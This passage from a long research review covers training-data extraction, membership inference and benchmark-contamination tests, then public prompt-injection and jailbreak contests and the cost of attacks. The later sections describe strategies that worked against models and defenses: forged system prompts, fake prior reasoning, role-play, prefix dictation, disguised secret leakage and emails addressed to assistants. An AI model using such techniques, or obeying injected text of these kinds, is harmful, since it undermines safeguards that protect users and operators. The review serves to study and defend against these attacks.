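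The results for Gemini and Grok are more relevant to ordinary use, since a plain request was enough to start the extraction, but few users would ask a chatbot to continue a novel 171 times, as the team did with Gemini. Neither study sampled real conversations or tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Ahmed and colleagues found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems they had tested in December 2025, after a 90-day disclosure period.

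Both studies provide strong evidence that the models contain the text. The repeated-word prompt included none of the passages the model produced, and the book prompts included only a few opening words, so the rest must have come from the models. Using a jailbreak does not weaken that conclusion, though it may matter in a copyright case, where courts can consider how easily a user could obtain the text.

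To estimate the risk in ordinary use, researchers would need to know how likely a model is to reproduce a passage in response to a typical request. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites two papers on methods for estimating the probability that an open model will continue a passage word for word or nearly so. But these methods need the model's output probabilities or control over how it selects each token, and Ahmed and colleagues had neither for the four commercial models.

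## Testing whether a book or benchmark was in the training data

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book already has the text, so she only needs evidence that the model learned from it. Membership inference can provide this evidence even if the model can't recite the book, but the evidence is weaker than what extraction provides. Anyone can compare an extracted passage with the original. A membership test produces a score, and the tester has to show that a text the model had never seen would rarely score so high.

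Researchers use similar tests to look for benchmark contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data. A model that has memorized the questions can score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Guessing missing names

One way to test whether a model was trained on a novel is to hide a character's name in a passage and ask the model to fill it in. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, did this with 571 works of fiction from 1749 to 2020. The team, mostly from Berkeley, took 100 passages from each book, each 40 to 60 tokens long and containing one character's name and no other names. A book's score was the share of names the model got right.

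The names are almost impossible to work out from the passages alone. Someone who always guessed "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time, and a member of the team who tried the test got every name wrong. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first *Harry Potter* book and 57% on *1984*. Its scores were far lower on most of the collection, averaging 24% on novels from before 1923, 3% on bestsellers and 2% on books by Black authors. Running all the passages through GPT-4 and ChatGPT cost about $400.

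The study had no control group of books that the models could not have seen, but it did include BERT, an older Google model whose training sources are known. BERT scored close to zero on every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it reached 13%, and the team then found that novel in a public copy of BERT's training data.

A high score rules out luck, but it doesn't show where the model encountered the text. GPT-4 did better on books whose passages turned up more often in Google searches, with a correlation of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Many results were quotations on review sites and in study guides, so GPT-4 could have learned some passages without training on the whole book. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that only OpenAI can settle this. For literary research, though, familiarity of any kind is a problem. When Chang's team asked GPT-4 to date a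 passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for those it had memorized least.

### Telling a book from its paraphrases

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a multiple-choice quiz to test whether a book was in the training data. The model is given an original passage and three paraphrases written by another model, and has to pick the original. Models tend to favor certain answer positions, so the tester asks each question in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages therefore produce 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct. The control group is books published after the model's training ended.

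The researchers, from the University of Lisbon, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Carnegie Mellon, collected 165 books. On the older, suspect books, ChatGPT chose the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%. These figures are the share of quiz questions answered correctly, although the paper's abstract presents them as accuracy in detecting suspect books. A model can answer many of the questions correctly without having seen the book. Ten people who took the quiz averaged 34%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The originals therefore don't stand out to people, but a language model may still recognize another model's style.

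Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used the quiz to test whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled text. They tested 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media that OpenAI had no license for. O'Reilly Media offers two full chapters and the opening of each remaining chapter as a free preview, and charges for the rest.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model's quiz scores separated books published before its training cutoff from later ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

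| Model | Quiz accuracy on newer books | AUROC, paywalled text | AUROC, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The GPT-4o result comes from 19 older books and five newer ones. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs of one older and one newer book. When the team shuffled the "older" and "newer" labels at random, only 1.4% of the shuffles separated the books this well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because there are so few books.

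Two of the five newer books were also partly available as drafts before the cutoff. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the true separation is probably larger than measured. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, is chief executive of the publisher, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

The team cautions against taking the higher figure for paywalled text as evidence that OpenAI got past the paywall. When they compared passages on either side of the point where the free preview ends, GPT-4o separated the free text slightly better (0.80 against 0.74). Even if the model trained on paywalled passages, they could have come from quotations or from LibGen, a pirate library that held all the books.

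### What counts as chance

Suppose a publisher tests one book with 100 passages and GPT-4o picks the original in 85 of them. Random guessing among four options would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The result is about 14 standard deviations above the average for guessing, so it seems conclusive.

But GPT-4o picks the original passage 78% of the time even for books published after its training cutoff, so 25% is the wrong baseline. With a 78% baseline, the expected score on 100 questions is 78, with a standard deviation of about 4.1. The chance of scoring 85 or more is then about 5%, which makes a score of 85 borderline evidence that the book was in the training data.

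This calculation still overstates the publisher's evidence because it assumes that every unseen book is equally easy, when some writing is harder to paraphrase convincingly. A safer method is to rank the suspect book against unseen ones. If the suspect book is no different from five unseen books, it has a one in six chance of getting the highest score, so coming first gives a p-value of 0.17. The publisher would need at least 99 comparable unseen books to reach 0.01. Rosenblat and colleagues got a lower p-value from five control books because they tested 19 suspect books together.

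Seen and unseen paragraphs are harder to tell apart when the model is better. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that the two could become indistinguishable once a model picks the original in more than 96% of unseen passages.

### Completing test questions

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) of the University of Arizona tested for contamination by asking a model to finish items from a dataset. They gave the model the dataset's name, the portion the item came from (such as "test" or "train"), the beginning of the item, and its label if it had one. They tried ten items from each portion and judged the portion contaminated if the model completed one item exactly or two almost exactly.

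By this rule, GPT-4 had trained on the test or validation portions of three of the seven datasets: AG News, WNLI and XSum. GPT-4 also judged whether each completion matched, and it agreed with two human experts in 27 of 28 cases. That agreement shows that GPT-4 could recognize copied text, but not how often the verdicts about training were right, because the experts saw the same completions.

Better support comes from a test in which the researchers deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, all of which their method then detected. The method also flagged the training portion of GSM8K, a set of math problems that OpenAI had said was in GPT-4's training data. These checks show that the method can find real contamination, but they don't measure false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, the missing sentence just replaces "it" with "the cat", so a model that knows the dataset's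 format might produce that sentence without having seen the item.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a test by Deng and colleagues (2023) in which the researcher removes a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Knowledge of the subject may lead a model to the right answer, but there are usually many possible wrong ones, so reproducing the missing option suggests that the model has memorized the question.

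The test needs only text and works with recent models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three guessed the missing option much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. The difference could come from contamination or from wrong options that are easier to predict in the older benchmarks. The researchers also had an interest in the result because they were promoting the new questions as resistant to contamination.

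### The order of the questions

A benchmark file usually lists its questions in a fixed but arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order along with the questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The Stanford team computes the log-probability of the whole file by adding up the log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it. It then does the same for m randomly shuffled versions. If the order is truly arbitrary and the model never saw the file, nothing distinguishes the published order from the shuffled ones. Each of the m + 1 versions is equally likely to rank first, second or anywhere else. The published order therefore has a probability of 1/(m + 1) of ranking first and (k + 1)/(m + 1) of ranking among the top k + 1. If k shuffled versions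 score higher than the published one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01 if none beats the published order and 0.05 if four do. The test doesn't need a control group of unseen benchmarks, because the shuffled versions serve as controls.

Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so the team's second version splits the file into blocks and shuffles the questions within each one. For each block, it subtracts the average score of the shuffled versions from the score of the original order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

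Oren and colleagues measured the method's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets. The second version of the method missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

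They found little sign of contamination in four well-known open models. The clearest case was Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which they considered borderline because they had run dozens of tests. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* also ran many tests, covering 14 models and four benchmarks, but treated any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of contamination. Even if no model were contaminated, about two or three of those 56 tests would be expected to fall below that level by chance.

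The test fails if the questions are not in an arbitrary order, for example because they are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files in MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, had this problem. The test can also miss a model that trained on the questions in a different order or in different words. It needs log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, so outsiders can't run it on models such as GPT-6 Astra that don't return them.

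### Why many tests looked better than they were

Most membership tests are simpler than Oren and colleagues'. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so a tester can compute the probability of a passage and classify it as training data if the value exceeds some threshold. One popular variant, Min-K% Prob, averages over only the least likely tokens, because a passage that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words with very low probability.

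To find out whether such a test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't. Few companies publish their training data, so researchers often assumed that old texts were in it and new ones were not. But texts from different years also differ in other ways. For example, an article that mentions ChatGPT is unlikely to date from 2020. A test that seems to detect whether a text was in the training data may therefore only be detecting when it was written.

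*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024), from Imperial College London and the company Sense Street, checked six datasets that researchers had used to evaluate such tests. In all six, a simple classifier based only on which words a text contained, without using a language model, found strong differences between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. High scores on those datasets are therefore poor evidence that a test detects training data.

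In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues compared members and non-members from similar sources and found that many tests performed close to chance. They suggest two reasons. A model that passes once through a huge dataset may retain little trace of any one text. Members and non-members also share many phrases, so a "new" article may consist largely of wording that was already in the training data. Better attacks might overcome the first problem, but the second raises the question of what counts as a member.

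The date problem affects the quiz less than it affects probability scores. The quiz compares each passage with paraphrases that have the same names and subject, so vocabulary typical of a particular year does little to identify the original. Rosenblat and colleagues also divided the books at false, earlier cutoff dates, which gave paragraph-level AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.64 at the real cutoff. That pattern fits training on the books better than gradual changes in style, but the confidence interval for the real cutoff began at 0.504, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

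Duarte and colleagues' book collection is harder to defend because many of the suspect books were bestsellers. The two groups of books therefore differed in popularity as well as age, and the researchers acknowledge that widely quoted passages could have raised the scores.

The quiz also depends on averaging over a whole book. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) adapted it to test single passages on GPT-3.5, and it scored only 58% to 63% on three performance measures.

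### The missing false-positive rate

A test that works well on average may not prove anything about a particular book. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang and colleagues consider a writer who wants to convince a judge that a developer used their text. The writer has to show that the test would rarely come out positive if the developer had not used it. Measuring that rate directly would mean training the same model many times without the book and counting the positive results. No outsider can do that with GPT-4o, and it would be very expensive for OpenAI.

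Testers estimate how likely a test is to be wrong about a disputed text by measuring how often it is wrong about other texts. This is valid only if the other texts resemble the disputed one in everything that affects the score, and usually nobody can establish that. For example, a famous novel and an obscure one from the following year may score differently for reasons unrelated to whether the model was trained on them.

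Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had raised a related objection about machine learning models in general. They found that tests often misclassified close neighbors of a training example as training examples. For a book, these neighbors might be reviews, summaries and later editions. A developer could discredit the test in court by showing such errors.

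This objection rules out treating an ordinary membership score alone as proof. It is a weaker objection to using such scores as a reason to investigate further or to ask a developer for its training records. Rosenblat and colleagues accept most of the objection, describing their results as preliminary and saying that quiz scores alone do not establish that OpenAI trained on the books.

### Tests with a known error rate

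Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random canaries, watermarked data and extraction. A canary is a unique piece of text planted in a document to reveal copying. The writer generates, say, 1,000 random sequences, publishes one at random and keeps the others secret, then later checks the probability the model assigns to each one. If the developer never used the document, the published sequence is no more likely than the others to rank first, so the false-positive rate is one in 1,000. The writer doesn't need to know anything about the model or its training data.

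Copyright traps apply this idea to published work. A rights holder hides made-up sequences in a book or on a web page and later tests the model for them. The main difficulty is getting the model to memorize them. Oren and colleagues could not detect whole test sets that appeared only once, so a single short trap would probably go undetected. Repeating the trap helps, but a developer that removes duplicate text may delete the copies. Traps also can't help with books that companies have already collected.

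The ordering test can meet the same standard. If the creators of a benchmark shuffle the questions before publishing it, the published order is a random choice among all possible orders, and even ten questions have more than 3.6 million. Oren and colleagues urge creators to shuffle their datasets and announce that they have done so, which takes almost no effort.

Extraction requires no preparation, and a model almost never reproduces a long passage word for word unless it was in the training data. But Ahmed and colleagues recovered little of most of the copyrighted books they tried, which means many authors can't get this evidence.

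A different reply is that the results were weak because the attacks were weak. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that strong attacks, which compare the target with reference models the attacker has trained, can succeed on large pre-trained models. This is evidence against the idea that training data leaves no detectable trace in a language model, but it doesn't give outsiders a practical test. Training suitable reference models is expensive, and for a closed model nobody outside the company knows what data to train them on.

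### Tests that need only text

As companies have withdrawn log-probabilities, researchers have developed ways to estimate them from ordinary answers. If a tester sends the beginning of a passage 100 times and the model continues with the original next word in 20 of its answers, that word has a probability of roughly 20%. Repeating this for each word in the passage gives an estimate for the whole text. But an unlikely word may never appear in the sample, which would make the estimated probability of both the word and the whole passage zero.

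In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) smooth the estimates before combining them. They tested the method on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of texts that were not in the training data, it identified an average of 42% of those that were. Random guessing would identify 5%.

It could also produce many false accusations. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data. The test would correctly flag 42 of those and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so more than half of the publisher's accusations would be false. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that can be added to existing tests to limit the share of false accusations. Any such guarantee presumably still depends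 on having texts that were not in the training data but are comparable to the disputed ones, which is the difficulty Zhang and colleagues identified.

Two more studies use only generated text. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) try to make such tests more reliable across subjects with a new way of sampling and scoring the answers. Repeated sampling can make these tests expensive, so *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) reduces the number of queries a contamination audit needs by concentrating on the parts of a text that reveal the most about whether it was in the training data.

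The newest closed models named in the results are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the removed-option test, and GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 for Niu and colleagues' probability estimates. Neither study reports results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

A negative result on any model is weak evidence that the book or benchmark was absent from its training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that detection can reveal a problem but never rule one out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this with experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model on benchmark questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Afterward, three detection methods had average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers conclude that the reinforcement learning hides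 the evidence, but those methods had scored only 0.51 to 0.56 before it. A method that uses a reference model for comparison still scored 0.88 after the first 64 steps of reinforcement learning.

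## Attack competitions and public datasets of attacks

In the experiments described so far, a few researchers, or programs they designed, wrote nearly all the attacks. A competition lets hundreds or thousands of outsiders try their own ideas. It also produces labeled data, because the contest software records every attempt and whether it worked, including failures that nobody would report to a company's reward program.

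A university could hardly afford to pay ordinary wages for as many attacks as a contest can collect. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest organized by researchers at the University of Maryland, the Mila institute and elsewhere, offered $37,500 in prizes. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people wrote about 600,000 prompts for it, which works out to about six cents of prize money per prompt, not counting the cost of running the models. Conventional user studies are much smaller. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which examined how people write jailbreaks, had 92 participants.

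### One contest step by step

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on machine learning security, in which teams tried to protect a secret and steal the secrets of other teams. The organizers, most of them at ETH Zurich, CISPA and Microsoft, gave each team $20 of credit to query the models.

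The secret was a random string of six letters and digits. The organizers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In the defense phase, a team could add up to 512 characters of instructions, a short program that edited the model's replies, and a language model that edited them again. The organizers tested each defense on ordinary questions, because one that refused every request would protect the secret but be useless, and they accepted 44 of 72 defenses.

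In the attack phase, teams could practice on every defense as much as they liked, with dummy secrets. They then had ten guesses at the real secret and lost points for each conversation they opened. If a team opened n conversations with a defense before guessing its secret, and k teams broke that defense in total, the team scored

(max(0, 1050 − 50n) + b) × 0.85^k.

The bonus b was normally 200 points for the first team to break a defense, 100 for the second, 50 for the third and zero for the rest. A team that broke a defense first, using three conversations, would score (900 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795 points, if one other team also broke it. The formula favored quick attacks on defenses that few other teams could break. The best defense was the one that the fewest teams broke. The top three attacks and top three defenses won cash from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, as well as travel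 grants.

Players agreed in advance to let the organizers publish their conversations. The public dataset contains all 137,063 conversations from the attack phase, along with the secret, the defense, the text before and after each filter, and a label for whether the attack succeeded. A few labels are wrong because some players extracted a secret in one conversation and submitted it from another.

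### Five contests compared

HackAPrompt players had to make a model abandon a task, such as translation, and print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. In Tensor Trust, an online game from Berkeley, players attacked each other (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). Each player wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only to someone with the right code, and anyone who got in without permission stole some of that player's in-game money. In HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust and the SaTML contest, players typed their attacks directly to the model. The organizers call this direct prompt injection, although the attacks weren't hidden in a document.

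Both 2025 contests included hidden instructions. In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft researchers ran from December 2024 to April 2025, players wrote an email that someone else's AI assistant would read. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defenses missed it, and the assistant then sent a message with the right recipient and content (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Players could see which of these stages they had passed, but not the assistant's reply.

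*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long challenge run by the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Players tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. Agents are models that can use tools, such as a patient database or an online shop. The researchers include Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who earlier helped develop the GCG suffix search.

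| Contest | Organizers | Target models | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | University of Maryland, Mila and others | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, FlanT5-XXL | Over 2,800 | 560,161 in practice; 41,596 submitted | 43,295 in practice; 34,641 submitted | $37,500 |
| Tensor Trust, 2023 | Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Harvard | GPT-3.5 Turbo | — | 126,808 | — | — |
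| SaTML, 2024 | ETH Zurich, CISPA, Microsoft and others | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B | 163 teams | 137,063 conversations | 5,461 | — |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | Microsoft | Phi-3-medium, GPT-4o mini | 839 | 461,640 | About 3,000 in the first phase | — |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Gray Swan AI, UK AI Security Institute | 22 models from eight companies | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |

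A dash marks a figure that the main text of the paper does not give.

Success rates depend heavily on how people played. In HackAPrompt, 8% of practice prompts worked, compared with 83% of submitted ones, because players mostly submitted prompts that had already worked. Attacks in the agent challenge succeeded in about 3% of attempts and 12.7% of sessions. Many attempts were also repeats. Only 208,095 of the LLMail-Inject prompts and 69,906 of the Tensor Trust attacks were distinct.

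Contests have continued since. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention a later contest, published in 2026 by Bazinska and colleagues, that gathered 194,331 attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* used a human contest to test defenses.

### Strategies that kept returning

Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the HackAPrompt data and earlier research into 29 techniques, and found that almost every prompt combined at least two instructions. Toyer and colleagues used software to group 3,912 successful Tensor Trust attacks by strategy. By their rough count, 374 simply asked or ordered the model to comply, 304 began with long runs of repeated characters and 221 dictated the opening words of the reply. The last two strategies resembled attacks from the research literature. Repeating characters was similar to the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, and dictating the opening words was similar to the prefix injection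 that Wei and colleagues studied.

The Tensor Trust data also includes the time of each attack, so researchers can trace how strategies spread. Most players began with direct requests. They then adopted a role-play in which the model was a talking door, and later a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat properly. Players could read the attacks used against their own accounts and copied the parts that worked, which a laboratory study with isolated participants would not have shown.

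The common strategies in the agent challenge relied on forgery. Players imitated the developer's system prompt, wrote fake reasoning in which the model had already approved the request, or pretended that a new session had begun. These forgeries exploit the unclear boundary between instructions and data that Greshake and colleagues described. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly. The two kinds of attack used different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

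The LLMail-Inject players used forged messages too, but some of their successful emails contained no technical tricks. One read like a note from a stressed colleague asking for a confirmation to be sent. Such an email is hard to filter because real office email is full of requests.

### How well attacks carried over

Schulhoff and colleagues reran successful HackAPrompt prompts on six models and found that they transferred, but inconsistently. Prompts written for GPT-3 worked better on GPT-4 than prompts written for ChatGPT did, perhaps because OpenAI had already fixed known weaknesses in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT prompts did poorly even on a newer version of ChatGPT.

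The pattern was clearer in the agent challenge, where attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength and the similarity of two models predict transfer. The organizers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, failed in nearly all scenarios. These rates are much higher than an ordinary attempt would achieve, because the attacker has a library of proven prompts and needs only one to work.

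Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the competition's emails on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. On earlier benchmarks for agents, which rely on a few fixed templates, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. A low score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles attacks that people write. For a 2026 revision, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from a list of the players' techniques. These attacks, which were not refined after failures, succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

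Making an attack from a game work on a real product is harder. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks from the game Tensor Trust to make ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard tell a political joke they normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting dangerous instructions took further manual work.

### How the defenses fared

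Players broke all 44 defenses in the SaTML contest at least once. The three winning teams all planted fake secrets in their system prompts, but attackers collected the fakes and told the model to ignore them. Many teams also wrote filters that deleted the secret from the model's replies. Attackers got around these by asking for the characters in a disguised form. Some filters helped the attackers, because if the model answered differently when the true secret appeared, they could confirm a guess without using up a scored attempt. The defenders knew exactly which six characters to protect, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, so their job was easier than that of a company that wants to block a whole subject.

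Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful conversations but only about 6% of the unsuccessful ones.

LLMail-Inject is better evidence about commercial defenses because it compared several on the same task:

- A text classifier from Microsoft looked for injections in the email.
- Spotlighting marked the email's text so that the model could distinguish it from instructions.
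- TaskTracker checked whether reading the emails shifted the model's internal activations.
- An LLM judge, a separately prompted language model, flagged suspicious messages.

The first column of figures gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defense on the level where attackers had to make GPT-4o mini send them a profit forecast from another email. The second gives the average number of submissions before a team's first success across all levels. The third gives the share of 1,000 genuine office emails that the defense wrongly flagged.

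| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | — | — |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | — | 10% |

Teams' results varied widely around the averages, but the combination was still clearly the strongest defense. In the second phase, with improved defenses, nobody beat it on GPT-4o mini. The organizers had changed several defenses at once, so they cannot tell which change mattered. The combination also flagged one real email in ten, which would annoy most users, and the organizers accept that it would need more tuning.

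Attacks that evaded detection were also less likely to work. The assistant tried to send the message in about 19% of cases where a defense had detected the attack, but in only 4% of cases where the attack went undetected. The mild wording that helped attacks escape detection often failed to influence the model.

### Prompts that ordinary users shared

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), named after a popular role-play jailbreak, studied jailbreaks that people wrote for their own purposes rather than for a contest. Between December 2022 and December 2023, the researchers, at CISPA and the company NetApp, gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly by the tags users had given them. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly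 on which were jailbreaks.

Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Starting in September 2023, sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to websites that collect prompts.

Five of the prompts had success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, success rates fell below 10% for about 71% of the prompts. But Shen and colleagues then raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86% by changing a tenth of the words. The update had apparently blocked particular wordings more than the techniques behind them.

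The test questions covered 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policy, and the prompts succeeded most often on political lobbying and legal opinions. Many people would not consider such answers dangerous, so a high overall success rate does not mean that a prompt worked equally well for getting weapons instructions.

### Limits and the organizers' replies

Volunteers choose their own targets, and scoring rules influence their choices. The HackAPrompt organizers expected GPT-3 to attract the most attempts. GPT-3 got about 56,000, compared with 277,000 for ChatGPT, which earned double points, and 228,000 for FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to correct for uneven effort by counting each team at most once per level, as in the table above. They concede that participation still affects this measure, but the ranking of the defenses stayed similar among teams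 that had solved several levels.

The goals were also artificial. ChatGPT often printed the phrase HackAPrompt required and then kept talking, which did not count as a success. Players therefore filled the prompt with thousands of characters so that the model had room for only a few more tokens, a trick they needed only because of the competition's rules. Schulhoff and colleagues defend using a fixed phrase because software can check it and nobody has to produce harmful text. They argue that a model that can be made to print an arbitrary phrase might also be made to print abuse or a damaging command. Their argument is plausible for software commands, which often need exact wording, but weaker for harmful requests, which safety training specifically teaches models to refuse.

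Companies whose products were under attack helped to pay for some contests. OpenAI was one of HackAPrompt's 13 sponsors, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the agent challenge, where players did not know which model they were attacking and the UK and US government AI safety institutes coordinated the judging. Microsoft tested its own classifier in LLMail-Inject and would not release it, but the organizers published its output for every submission and reported that it was the weakest detector. This is some evidence that sponsorship did not suppress unfavorable results.

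Attack datasets go out of date quickly. Schulhoff and colleagues call their dataset a snapshot and found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. Old attacks remain useful for training defenses and studying technique, but a new model may resist them only because its developer trained it on them.

Publishing attacks could help criminals as well as defenders. Schulhoff and colleagues released everything without first giving companies private access, reasoning that effective jailbreaks were already easy to find and that their data contained nothing harmful. Debenedetti and colleagues consider the risk small because their attacks only extract short secrets. The organizers of the agent challenge planned to release test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to discourage misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to known attacks. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues,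 the challenge's dataset is still not public, so outside researchers cannot check the largest of the five collections.

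## What an attack costs in queries, dollars and hours

The prices mentioned so far range from $0.20 for retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo to $171,800 in prizes for a public contest. Some cover a single success and others a whole experiment, and very few include wages.

### A cost formula

Suppose an attacker sends n queries about one harmful request, each with a input tokens and b output tokens. If the provider charges p dollars per input token and q dollars per output token, the queries cost

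n × (a × p + b × q).

In September 2026, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price, a query with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.004 + $0.020, or $0.024, and 20 such queries cost $0.48.

A whole project costs

C = Q + J + A + D + w × h,

where Q is the cost of the queries for all the requests, J the cost of the judge, A the cost of the attacking model if there is one, D the cost of failed runs during development, w the hourly wage and h the hours worked. Dividing C by the number of successes gives the cost per success.

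The other terms can easily exceed the $0.48 for 20 queries. A judge reads both the prompt and the answer, about 2,000 tokens, and might write 100 tokens. At the same prices, that adds $0.20 over 20 queries, or $0.60 with a panel of three judges. If the attack uses all 20 queries on every request and works on half of them, the queries alone cost $0.96 per success. If the target writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and the provider bills them as output, the 20 queries cost $4.48. Ten hours of work at $50 an hour cost $500, which would pay for the original 20 queries on more than 1,000 requests.

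### Reported costs

Gautam and colleagues gave a fairly detailed breakdown of the cost of running AUTORISE, a system in which a coding agent rewrites the attack program. The two main runs cost a total of $115.85 in API fees and took about 15.4 hours. The run against models such as GPT-4o found 579 jailbreaks for $41.07, or seven cents each, and covered all eight categories of harm within the first $5 of spending. The run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini found 258 jailbreaks for $74.78, or 29 cents each. The system's three judges accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending.

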